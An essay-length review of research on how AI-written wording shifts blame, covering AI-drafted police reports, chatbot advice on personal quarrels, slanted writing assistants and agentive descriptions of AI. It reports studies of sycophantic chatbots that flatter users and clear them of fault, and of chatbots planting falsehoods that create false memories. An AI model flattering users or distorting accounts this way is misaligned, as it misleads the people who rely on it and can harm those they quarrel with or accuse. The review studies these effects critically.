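Researchers have asked readers what they think of text edited by a model, but not whom they blame for the events it describes. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers. The edited passages contained more negations and adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "because" or "although". Twenty specialists then compared 200 of the passages with the originals. They tended to find the edited versions clearer and more exciting, with no reliable difference in trustworthiness. If this also holds for accident reports, readers would have no particular reason to distrust a model's phrasing. It may not hold, because research papers rarely describe events for which someone is to blame.

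There seems to be no published experiment that compares how readers assign blame after reading an assistant's and people's ordinary accounts of the same event, though a more thorough search might find one. The effect that Moreno-Medina and colleagues measured for reports of a police killing can't be used to estimate the difference, because nobody knows how often a model leaves out the officer altogether. A model could also name the officer in the first sentence and then repeatedly write "the incident" and "the confrontation", a mixture their experiment did not test.

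## Police reports drafted by AI

Some American police officers now start their reports from an AI draft, produced by software such as Draft One from Axon, which also dominates the body camera market. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) described its use in Oklahoma City. Within a year, 326 agencies were testing such drafting, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Axon employees. The officer who edits the draft usually took part in the event, so he may care a great deal about whom it presents as the agent.

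### From the microphone to the signature

In the process Kulkarni and colleagues describe, the officer uploads the body-camera recording and enters the type of incident and the seriousness of any charge. The language model doesn't use these details, so that they can't prejudice the draft. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and the model turns the transcript into a narrative, following standing instructions about quality and safety. Where the transcript lacks necessary information, the model adds a bracketed prompt that begins with "INSERT". The officer must edit every prompt before continuing, and then signs with their full name.

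The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025. EFF reports that the model is a variant of ChatGPT and doesn't process the video. Officers can delete the bracketed prompts, and on at least three occasions a bug let them bypass the safeguards against submitting a draft unread.

Because the model depends on speech, Axon tells officers in its guide to "narrate out loud" and "echo back" what suspects say. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, an account of the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson's work, argues that the software is changing how officers behave in this way. Narrating may also give officers more influence over the record. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", that action appears in the transcript whether or not it happened.

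Most people who later use the report weren't at the incident. A supervisor approves it, a prosecutor uses it to decide on charges, a judge may rely on it when deciding whether to detain someone before trial, and a defence lawyer searches it for inconsistencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* also lists insurers, who use police reports to assess liability, and officers themselves, who reread them before testifying months or years later. The American Civil Liberties Union points out that the report is often the only official account of an incident (ACLU, 2024). In minor cases, prosecutors may investigate little further. The report's wording can also reach the public, since news stories about police killings tend to leave out the officer when the police account does.

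### Who moved first

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a driver speeding in a school zone. The officer is the subject of six of its nine sentences, the driver is the subject of two, and "the traffic stop" is the subject of one. The officer is the narrator, so "I" is the natural subject, and leaving him out is probably harder than in a press release. The draft has seven INSERT prompts, including one about how he measured the speed.

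Even this simple draft interprets what people said. It reports that the driver "acknowledged the infraction", which amounts to an admission. He may have said "Yes, I was speeding" or only "Oh, sorry", and a prosecutor can't tell which from the draft. EFF raises a similar concern about suspects who say "yeah" to show they are listening, which a model could report as agreement or even a confession.

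Physical force is harder to describe from audio. Suppose the recording contains an officer shouting "Stop resisting!", then a thud and a man's cry of pain. The model could write any of the following.

| Possible text in the draft | Who acts in it | What the audio supports |
|---|---|---|
| The man pulled away, and I took him to the ground. | The man, then the officer | The fall is likely, but the man's movement is a guess. |
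| I took the man to the ground. | The officer | The fall is likely, though the man might have tripped. |
| The man was taken to the ground. | Somebody | The same as for the previous sentence. |
| A struggle ensued. | Nobody in particular | Something physical happened. |
| [INSERT how the man came to be on the ground] | Nobody yet | The model leaves the question to the officer. |

The shouted order doesn't establish who moved first, because it is the officer's own description of what the man was doing. The first sentence in the table supplies both an agent and a reason for the officer to use force, so it affects two separate steps in how readers judge blame. "A struggle ensued" avoids guessing who moved first by turning the action into a noun, which language models tend to do anyway. The INSERT prompt is the most honest option, and Axon says it calibrated Draft One to prevent speculation.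 But there seems to be no published count of how often the software produces each option when officers use force.

The officer who answers an INSERT prompt was at the scene but has a stake in the answer. He will immediately correct a false statement that he struck first. But if the draft says "the man was taken to the ground" and he expects a complaint, he has little reason to add that he did it. Editing could therefore favour the officer even if the model did not. Researchers could test this by comparing drafts with signed reports, but EFF found that Draft One deleted the draft as soon as the officer closed the window. EFF notes that if a report says a suspect "made a threatening gesture", nobody can tell whether the officer added this or the model guessed it from the audio.

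Some mistakes in AI-drafted police reports are easy to spot. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a case in Heber City in which an AI program wrote that an officer had become a frog. A body camera had recorded dialogue from the Disney film "The Princess and the Frog", which was playing in the background. If the film had been a crime drama and the program had attributed one of its lines to the suspect, the officer might have had more trouble noticing the mistake.

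Video would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four experimental systems on 27 publicly released recordings from British body cameras. The systems had to list the events, identify who did what to whom, and label each line of speech as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The best system mislabeled the speaker for 27.7% of utterances, and the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported. The weakest system's figures were 47.6% and 29.5%.

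These rates don't apply directly to Draft One. Most of the clips came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents. Another AI model judged whether each event had support. Its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 test events, but it also counted partly supported and duplicate events as unsupported. No measure separately counts events in which a system named the wrong person as the agent. The systems did worst on three recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, which is worrying because people are especially likely to dispute who started a noisy confrontation.

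An officer can also tell the model who did what before it writes anything. Techdirt's *ChatGPT Is Pitching In To Help Federal Officers Misrepresent Confrontations With Protesters* criticises the use of ChatGPT for reports on such confrontations. It distinguishes asking a model what a recording shows from asking it for a summary that assumes someone attacked the officer. In the second case, the report may be grammatically flawless and state who performed every action, but the model has only repeated the officer's claim about who the aggressor was.

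### What a draft does to memory

An officer who reads a draft after a long shift may have trouble separating what it says from what he remembers. The ACLU of Missouri's *AI-generated police reports raise concerns around transparency, bias* argues that officers should therefore record their memories before they see the AI's draft.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this concern, reported in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read either an accurate AI-generated report of the incident or one with false details, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened. The false details significantly impaired their memory and influenced their perceptions, especially among people who identified strongly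 with the police.

People who identify with the police may trust a police report more, which would fit the finding that people resist a frame less when they find its source credible. Officers presumably identify with the police more than most participants did, so the report's framing could influence them more. But officers experienced the event, while participants only read about it, and first-hand memories may be harder to change.

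Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. In their journal abstract, they call these "largely effective" at reducing the effects, but in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they mention only "partial protection". The two descriptions are consistent if the safeguards removed most of the effect, but police departments should plan for only partial protection because one remaining false detail can decide a case.

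This experiment varied the facts in the reports rather than the grammar. A false report might say that the wife struck her husband when he had struck her, whereas "a blow was struck" is true but leaves out who did it. The results therefore don't show that an agentless draft would make anyone forget who acted, though earlier experiments on memory for accidents make this reasonable to test. They also don't show that AI text is especially dangerous, because the experiment compared accurate AI reports with inaccurate ones. A human-written report with the same mistakes might have done just as much harm.

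Conversations with a chatbot can distort memory too. After early experiments in which chatbots interviewed witnesses, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested subtler misinformation on 180 people. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that their chatbot inserted small falsehoods into its conversations with users, which could lead them to form false memories. The researchers were studying what a malicious chatbot could do, whereas Axon wants Draft One to be accurate. But an accidental error in a draft could have the same effect on an officer's memory as a deliberate falsehood.

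The INSERT prompts resemble leading questions. In Axon's sample draft, the officer is prompted for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation", which implies that the officer had one in mind. That is harmless at a traffic stop. After an arrest, however, a hypothetical prompt to describe "the suspect's resistance" would imply that the suspect resisted, and an officer with a hazy memory might add details they don't remember. An evaluator could easily check real drafts for such prompts.

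*Law and (rec)order* describes a study in which eleven officers wrote statements after a use-of-force training exercise, then amended them after watching their own recordings. The amended reports were more accurate but still contained some errors. Anderson (2025) notes that some officers want to watch the footage before writing because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility. But an officer who watches first also learns what the camera missed, and the ACLU of Missouri warns that a dishonest officer could use this knowledge to hide misconduct. It seems better for officers to write a short statement from memory before looking at the footage and the AI draft.

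### Can supervisors judge the result?

Supervisors are supposed to catch bad reports, but they may not notice what the software has changed. The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues asked 92 senior officers, with an average of almost 22 years' experience in approving reports, to evaluate 80 reports from a randomised trial. Draft One had helped to write 20 of them, according to an ACLU article that quotes Adams at length. The officers' guesses about which ones were no better than chance.

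The raters scored the AI-assisted reports about as highly overall but lower for accuracy. The accuracy difference would move an average report from the 50th to the 36th percentile (a Cohen's d of roughly 0.36). The p-value was 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. But Adams and colleagues compared six aspects of quality, and if the six comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 about 26% of the time. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six aspects, which is further evidence against them, but weaker than it looks because the same people rated the same reports on every aspect.

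The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how well it matched the event. Reviewers approved about 22% of the reports whether or not AI had helped write them, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less complete. The ACLU article is therefore too optimistic in taking the ratings as a sign that AI prose doesn't fool experienced managers. A sergeant may accept a phrase like "a struggle ensued" without ever asking who started the struggle.

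Axon's study was more favourable to its product. Twenty-four outside experts rated 59 ordinary reports and 59 that officers had edited from Draft One drafts, with two ratings per report on a scale from 1 to 5. The Draft One reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and almost the same for neutrality and objectivity. Axon selected the reports from agencies that share data with it, and officers were not randomly assigned to use the software, so the officers or cases may have differed in other ways. The two significant results had p-values of 0.033 and 0.019 among five comparisons, so they need the same caution as the accuracy result of Adams and colleagues.

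The experts defined neutrality in terms of biased tone and toxic language, so a report could get full marks for neutrality even if it left out who used force. Axon separately counted "very active" words about suspects, such as "run" as opposed to "walk" or "sit", which comes closer to measuring agency. The count averaged 1.9 in ordinary reports and 0.76 in those written with Draft One. Axon suggests that the milder wording may better support the presumption of innocence.

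A less flattering explanation is that a model working from a transcript has fewer actions to describe, because a microphone doesn't record whether somebody ran or walked. If the suspect did run, "ran" is the accurate word. Axon also reports this count only for suspects. If Draft One used equally mild words for what officers did, such as "guided him to the ground" instead of "threw him to the ground", the count would not show it.

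*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) provides more direct evidence on wording. It studied ADA, a different tool, which drafted witness statements for Hertfordshire police in England from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. A witness statement should use the witness's own words and include any swearing by the person she accuses. ADA's statements were mostly academic in style and used words that witnesses normally wouldn't. They described the specific incident poorly and contained small omissions and errors, including some details the AI had invented. The tool helped people who struggled to write statements, but experienced officers did better without it.

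Academic prose is full of nominalizations. In an invented example, a woman says "he kicked the door in" and her statement mentions "damage to the door during the altercation". The statement should preserve her account, but it omits the man who kicked the door. ADA's developers had already prepared a revised version when the evaluation appeared, but the finding about style is still a good reason to compare such statements with the recordings, verb by verb.

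Checking a draft takes time, but Draft One's main selling point is speed. Officers told Axon that it saved them almost 22 minutes per report. However, Adams and colleagues found no time savings in an earlier randomised trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024), and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that extra checks offset some of ADA's gains. A department that expects officers to finish sooner may not encourage them to check whether a draft omits who performed an action.

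### What California requires

Until October 2025, Utah was the only state with a disclosure rule for AI-drafted police reports, according to FlaglerLive. California then passed a broader law, SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*). The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 524*) requires police agencies to have a policy that any report written with AI must name the program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that he or she reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct".

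Agencies must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used AI and any footage the report was based on. Vendors may not sell or share police data, though they may access it to improve their systems. The law covers state and local agencies but not the federal officers whom Techdirt criticised.

Under California's SB 524 as enacted, the only draft police must keep is the "first draft", defined as the initial text produced solely by AI. The law's audit trail need not record edits. However, *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI-assisted police reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, mentions all drafts and an audit trail that shows who made edits. An earlier version of the bill did require all drafts, which may explain the confusion.

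The first draft is the most useful document the law preserves for studying blame. If it reads "a struggle ensued" and the signed report reads "he shoved me", the officer chose to name who acted, and a defence lawyer can ask him why. But EFF notes that an officer may generate several drafts of the same report. If he signs an edited version of the third draft, comparing it with the first will mix up his changes with the model's.

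The other two safeguards are weaker than they appear. An officer can honestly certify that "the man was taken to the ground" is true and correct, because leaving out who did it doesn't make the sentence false. And a label saying that AI drafted the report may not change how people read it. Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* describes an earlier experiment in which a biased AI-written article influenced people whether or not they knew that AI had written it, and a simple disclaimer made no difference. The label is more useful to a lawyer, who learns from it that there is a first draft to ask for.

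Supporters of the law mostly make this legal argument. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association says that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors or biases. One of Axon's product managers said the company had chosen not to store drafts because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, which doesn't oblige an officer to save every version. EFF replies that a word processor doesn't write the text. EFF concluded that Draft One, as it worked in July 2025, could not comply with the bill.

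Some critics want police to stop using these tools, with or without a label. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept any narrative written with AI, although they wrote in a memo that they might accept them once the technology improves. A report on the City of Berkeley's website (2026) advises against adopting the software for now because nobody has proven that it works and it poses risks to civil liberties and officers' jobs. If Berkeley's police propose to adopt it anyway, the report recommends waiting for more research or running a pilot with a research institution.

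The best argument for the software is that human-written reports aren't very good either. Axon says officers often make mistakes because they write under stress and in a hurry. In the online law journal Jotwell, a review of Ferguson's work concedes that many police narratives already consist of stock phrases with the names and dates changed. Police departments used the phrase "officer-involved shooting" years before Draft One existed. A model that consistently wrote "I shot him" would improve on many human reports, and a company could instruct its model to write that way.

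The review nevertheless describes as persuasive Ferguson's argument that it matters who writes the first draft. If an officer wrote "a struggle ensued" himself, a defence lawyer can ask him why, and the officer may remember something he left out. If the model wrote it, the officer can only explain why he didn't change it. Under SB 524, the AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, but the report he signs does, including every phrase he kept from the draft.

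## Quarrels described to a chatbot, and the user's own sense of fault

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister or flatmate is usually the only person who reads the reply, whereas a police report has several readers who might challenge it. The model also has only the user's side of the story. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. A reply can affect how far users feel at fault by giving a verdict, such as "you did nothing wrong". It might also do so without a verdict, through slanted wording such as "things got heated" when the user had shouted.

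### How people tell their side

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. The most popular comment after 18 hours determines the verdict. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, analysed 22,795 posts in which the verdict went against either the author (40%) or the other person (60%). They used semantic role labelling to find the agents and the "patients", the people or things that an action affects.

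The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that people tend to blame agents and excuse patients, so it helps to present oneself as a victim. The forum posts fit this theory only weakly. Authors made up 50.2% of the agents in posts where they lost and 48.2% in posts where they won. They made up 23.2% and 23.8% of the patients, respectively. These differences are tiny, though with so many posts they are unlikely to be due to chance. Software that guessed the verdict from a post's length alone correctly identified an average of 55% of the posts with each verdict, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Adding information about agents and patients raised this to 56%.

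Passives about the author, such as "I was removed from the bridal party", were more common in posts whose author won. The researchers had expected the opposite, because making a victim the subject of a sentence can increase blame. The paper reports that such sentences made up 45.8% of the passives when the author won and 37.4% when the author lost. But it also reports 1.39 passives per post, 30.5% of them about the author, which works out at 0.424 per post, exactly the paper's overall "rate". The two percentages are therefore probably averages of 0.458 and 0.374 such passives per post, and much of the difference may arise because the winning authors' posts were about 15% longer.

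An author whose friend removed her from a bridal party has a grievance, and the passive is a natural way to report it. The count also excludes the passives that matter most for agent omission. If an author broke a vase and writes "the vase was broken", the software doesn't count this as a passive about the author because the subject is the vase.

In *The blame game*, Xi and Singh (2023) found a similar pattern for agents and patients in 32,696 later posts. The odds of blame, meaning the chance that the post's author loses divided by the chance that the author wins, were 1.93 times as high for authors as agents and 0.53 times as high for authors as patients. The first figure seems to compare an author who is never the agent with one who always is. For a more realistic increase of ten percentage points in how often the author is the agent, the odds would rise by only about 7%.

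Neither study shows that wording changed anyone's verdict. People who did more harm have more of their own actions to describe. Authors who feel guilty may also write differently, and Zhou and colleagues point out that commenters may then respond more to the author's self-blame than to what the author did. Voters can also see other people's comments before they vote.

### The same quarrel retold

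Researchers can run a cleaner test on a model, because they can give it the same quarrel in different words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from the forum in eleven ways each. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, then gave 129,156 verdicts on whether the post's author, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault in the rewritten posts. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all preserved the conflict.

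| What changed | Example | Verdicts that differed from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, same post again | – | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A surface detail | A different time of day | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| First person, without the forum's language | The post ends with "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Third person | The author becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

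Small edits to the content changed about as many verdicts as asking the same question again, while retelling the quarrel in the third person changed more than a quarter. The switch from "I" to "the main person" probably explains only part of this, since a first-person version without the forum's language changed almost as many. The researchers also tailored the judging instructions to each format, which could have affected the verdicts too, since moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of them. Across all the rewrites, 42% of the changed verdicts did not alter whether the model blamed the author. For example, the model sometimes went from blaming the author alone to blaming everyone.

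None of the eleven rewrites changed "I broke her vase" to "her vase broke", so the study doesn't show whether users can get a milder verdict by leaving themselves out of the sentence.

Claiming innocence seems to make a verdict against a post's author more likely, though. In one post, a man whose girlfriend often became anxious after drinking caffeine had tried to talk her out of a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models returned a verdict that no one was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four returned verdicts against him. Across all posts, adding a sentence like this raised the share of verdicts against the author by 1.9 percentage points. Similarly, people judge a culprit less harshly for saying "I broke it".

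These models had been asked to judge. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave them only the story, as an ordinary user might, the share of replies that put the fault on the author alone fell from 38% to 9%, in a sample chosen to include many authors at fault. Another 21% gave no verdict. Another model sorted these free-form replies into categories, which is difficult. Two people who sorted 100 of them agreed on the exact category in only 66% of cases, but on whether the reply implicated the author in 89%. The drop is too large for sorting errors to explain easily. A user who only tells a model about a quarrel is therefore much less likely to be told they were wrong than a user who asks for a ruling.

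The verdict can also depend on whether the people in the quarrel are men or women. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, used GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 forum posts with every combination of male or female author and opponent. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, then judged each version. Making the author a woman reduced the author's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model, while making the opponent a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

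Most quarrels got the same verdict whatever the genders, so the second effect is smaller than it sounds. Changing one person's gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts. Some of those changes were random, since the models did not always repeat their own verdicts, but random changes should favour men and women equally. Of the changed verdicts, 64% to 73% favoured women, a net shift of 2 to 5 percentage points across all comparisons. Changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one, or the reverse, but that can't easily explain the result, because the effect of one person's gender did not reliably depend on the other's.

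In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to pay for itself. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. GPT-5 mini also described his influence on his partner differently. It told the man with a boyfriend that "his decision to enroll or quit is on him, not you", but told the man with a girlfriend that his condition for moving would "effectively pressure her career decisions". A user who disagreed with the verdict might still accept that description of what he had done. Sharma and colleagues counted verdicts, so it's unclear how often the descriptions also change.

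On the forum, too, Xi and Singh found that voters were more likely to blame men, both as authors and as the other person in the quarrel. But the men and women were describing different quarrels, so the finding doesn't show that the voters were biased.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 posts in which a forum had judged the author to be at fault. On average, the models said the author was not at fault in 51% of them. The researchers then ran two experiments to test how such replies affect people.

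In the first study, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person who had asked a forum for advice about it. They then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

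In the second experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot made them feel 1.04 points (25%) more in the right than the non-sycophantic one did, and 0.49 points (10%) less willing to make repairs. These effects were smaller than in the first experiment, which is not surprising because people remembered their own quarrel and did not depend on a paragraph of text. They were still substantial after a single conversation. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

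It's less clear that flattery was responsible. In the first experiment, the comparison group read that they were wrong, so the gap could have arisen because the flattering reply reassured people, because the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In that experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

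The same researchers also had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or use no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounts for much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although the studies asked slightly different questions. Someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, for instance by deciding that the quarrel was nobody's fault.

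People's sense of fault moved towards the chatbot's verdict, whichever reply had the larger effect. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one.

A flattering reply usually redescribes the event as well as judging it. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes GPT-4o's answer to someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The answer described this as not wrong, praised the person's "intention to clean up after yourselves" and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins. It presented the user's action as a good intention and the park as the party that had failed to act. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

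Cheng and colleagues also found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely than their non-sycophantic one to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. This may be one reason why people became less willing to repair the relationship, but nobody varied it separately from the verdict. In the first experiment, the researchers made some replies sound human and others machine-like. Siding with the user had an effect in both styles, so warmth alone can't explain it. Their experiments did not test whether "you shouted at her" and "voices were raised" would have different effects.

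### Writing with a slanted assistant

The best evidence that a model can influence its users without telling them what to conclude comes from research on writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed GPT-3 to argue for one side.

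The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued for its side, although participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift in attitude had a Cohen's d of about 0.2 in either direction, similar to the effect of leaving a police officer out of a news report. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

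Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later tested 2,582 people with newer models, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first of their two experiments, on standardised tests in schools, attitudes moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and they moved even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift.

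In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's attitudes weeks before having them write about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions supported. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. A warning should have helped if people had simply taken the suggestions for an impartial opinion. Williams-Ceci suggests that they may instead have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, or that the assistant's arguments came to mind more easily.

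These results make it plausible that drafting an apology with a model could change how guilty the sender feels. Someone who replaces "I'm sorry that I" with the suggestion "things got out of hand" might come to remember the quarrel that way. But the experiments concerned public issues on which many people have no firm view, whereas someone apologizing for a quarrel knows more about it than the model does. The suggestions in the experiments also contained arguments, not just different grammar.

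The closest evidence on whether wording affects how much people blame themselves is still Toskos Dils's study of bilinguals, who rated their own blame for past accidents differently depending on which language they used to write about the accidents. There seems to be no experiment in which a chatbot rewords a user's account of a quarrel without judging who was at fault. Researchers could ask people to describe a real quarrel, then show them a summary that says either "you shouted and she left" or "there was shouting and she left" before they rate their own fault. Since the participants already know who shouted, missing information could not explain a difference between the groups.

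## "The AI did it": describing an AI system as the one who acted

A sentence about an AI system can leave out the people who built or used it, just as "a car hit a cyclist" leaves out the driver. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) compares "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" with "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors" to find cancers early. Both can describe the same events, but the second presents the product, rather than the doctors, as saving lives. If Scan AI had missed the cancers, the choice of subject might affect whom readers blame. An AI system may also write such a sentence about itself, as when a coding assistant reports "I deleted the wrong folder".

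Petersen and Almor cite earlier experiments in which people held radon gas and obesity more responsible for harm when the text made them grammatical agents. Readers may take such grammar more literally when it describes a chatbot, because a chatbot talks. Treating a non-human thing as if it had a human mind, with intentions, is called anthropomorphism. Software companies use "AI agent" in a different sense, for a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, whereas any program, even a spreadsheet, can be the grammatical agent of a sentence.

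### Dangerous advice from "Dr. A.I."

Petersen and Almor gave students a short story in which a language model called "Dr. A.I." gives dangerous health advice and many patients end up in hospital. One version made the AI the subject of transitive verbs, and the other presented it as an instrument. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company that created it and the patients, each on a scale from 1 to 100. They also rated their own experience with AI.

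The analysis included 122 of the 157 students recruited. These students held the company most responsible (70 on average), followed by the AI (49) and the patients (43). These averages did not differ between the two versions. But the ratings of the AI clustered at 0, 50 and 100, as if some students thought a machine couldn't be responsible for anything and others thought it fully responsible. An average describes such answers badly, so Petersen and Almor used ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the ratings.

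In this analysis, only students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible after the agentive version (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). A z-value is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually call a result significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2. Petersen and Almor also report that students held the company less responsible after the agentive version (z = −2.01), especially those with more AI experience (z = 2.42).

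Petersen and Almor had expected experience to protect people from the wording, because someone who knows how a chatbot works has less need to imagine a mind inside it. The results for the AI fit this idea, but those for the company don't, since the experienced students' judgments apparently shifted more. Petersen and Almor suggest that these students accepted the story's account of an AI acting by itself but refused to hold a machine responsible, so some of the responsibility disappeared. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

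The printed numbers may also contradict Petersen and Almor's conclusion that everyone held the company less responsible when the wording was agentive. In the analyses for both the AI and the company, the effect of the version is negative and its interaction with experience is positive. For the AI, they take this to mean that agentive wording raised responsibility among the least experienced students and that the rise disappeared with experience. If they coded the two versions the same way for the company, agentive wording also raised the company's responsibility among the least experienced students and lowered it only among the others. Another researcher could check this because the data are public. The p-value printed beside z = −2.01 is also slightly wrong and should be about 0.044, not 0.036.

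The sample was small, and "experienced" overstates how much experience the students had. Half rated their experience at 10 or below, and only 42 were above the average of about 20. The researchers also excluded students who misremembered the story, including one who wrote that "an online Dr." had handed out medication. If the agentive version led more readers to mistake Dr. A.I. for a person, this rule removed some of the people the wording had influenced most. The study is therefore modest evidence that agentive wording makes novices hold an AI more responsible, and weak evidence that it helps the company.

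In a later dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) recorded readers' eye movements and found that agentive descriptions of AI made it easier to process sentences that combined an AI subject with a verb that normally needs a living one. This effect arose during reading, before anyone asked for a verdict, which fits the idea that wording changes how readers picture an event. But a reader who easily accepts "the AI decided" may still think its maker entirely to blame. Petersen also found that agentive descriptions made people hold AI systems more responsible for both good and bad outcomes.

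A much larger experiment found that anthropomorphic wording had little effect on how people assigned responsibility. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for invented harms. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on any of the three rankings.

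These texts explained the technology in general and did not describe the harms that participants judged. In the sample question that Hou and colleagues give, a restaurant's "chatbot gives incorrect information" about opening hours, so participants read an agentive description of the harm whichever text they had been given. Another 97 people read alarming articles about AI and became more pessimistic about its effect on society, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. Perhaps no general text would easily change these rankings. The experiment is good evidence that a few pages of human-like language don't quickly change whom people blame, but we can't learn much from it about the wording of an accident report.

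### Less blame or a smaller share?

Describing an AI system as the one who acted may draw attention to the people who built it, although critics worry that it also lets a company hide behind its AI. In 2018, the auction house Christie's advertised a portrait made with a machine-learning algorithm as "not the product of a human mind" and sold it for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer whose published code the collective had apparently reused.

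In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues described an AI to some participants as an artist's tool and to others as the artist itself. The second group held the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible, but they also held the technologist who had created the algorithm more responsible. When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, the second group likewise assigned a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist.

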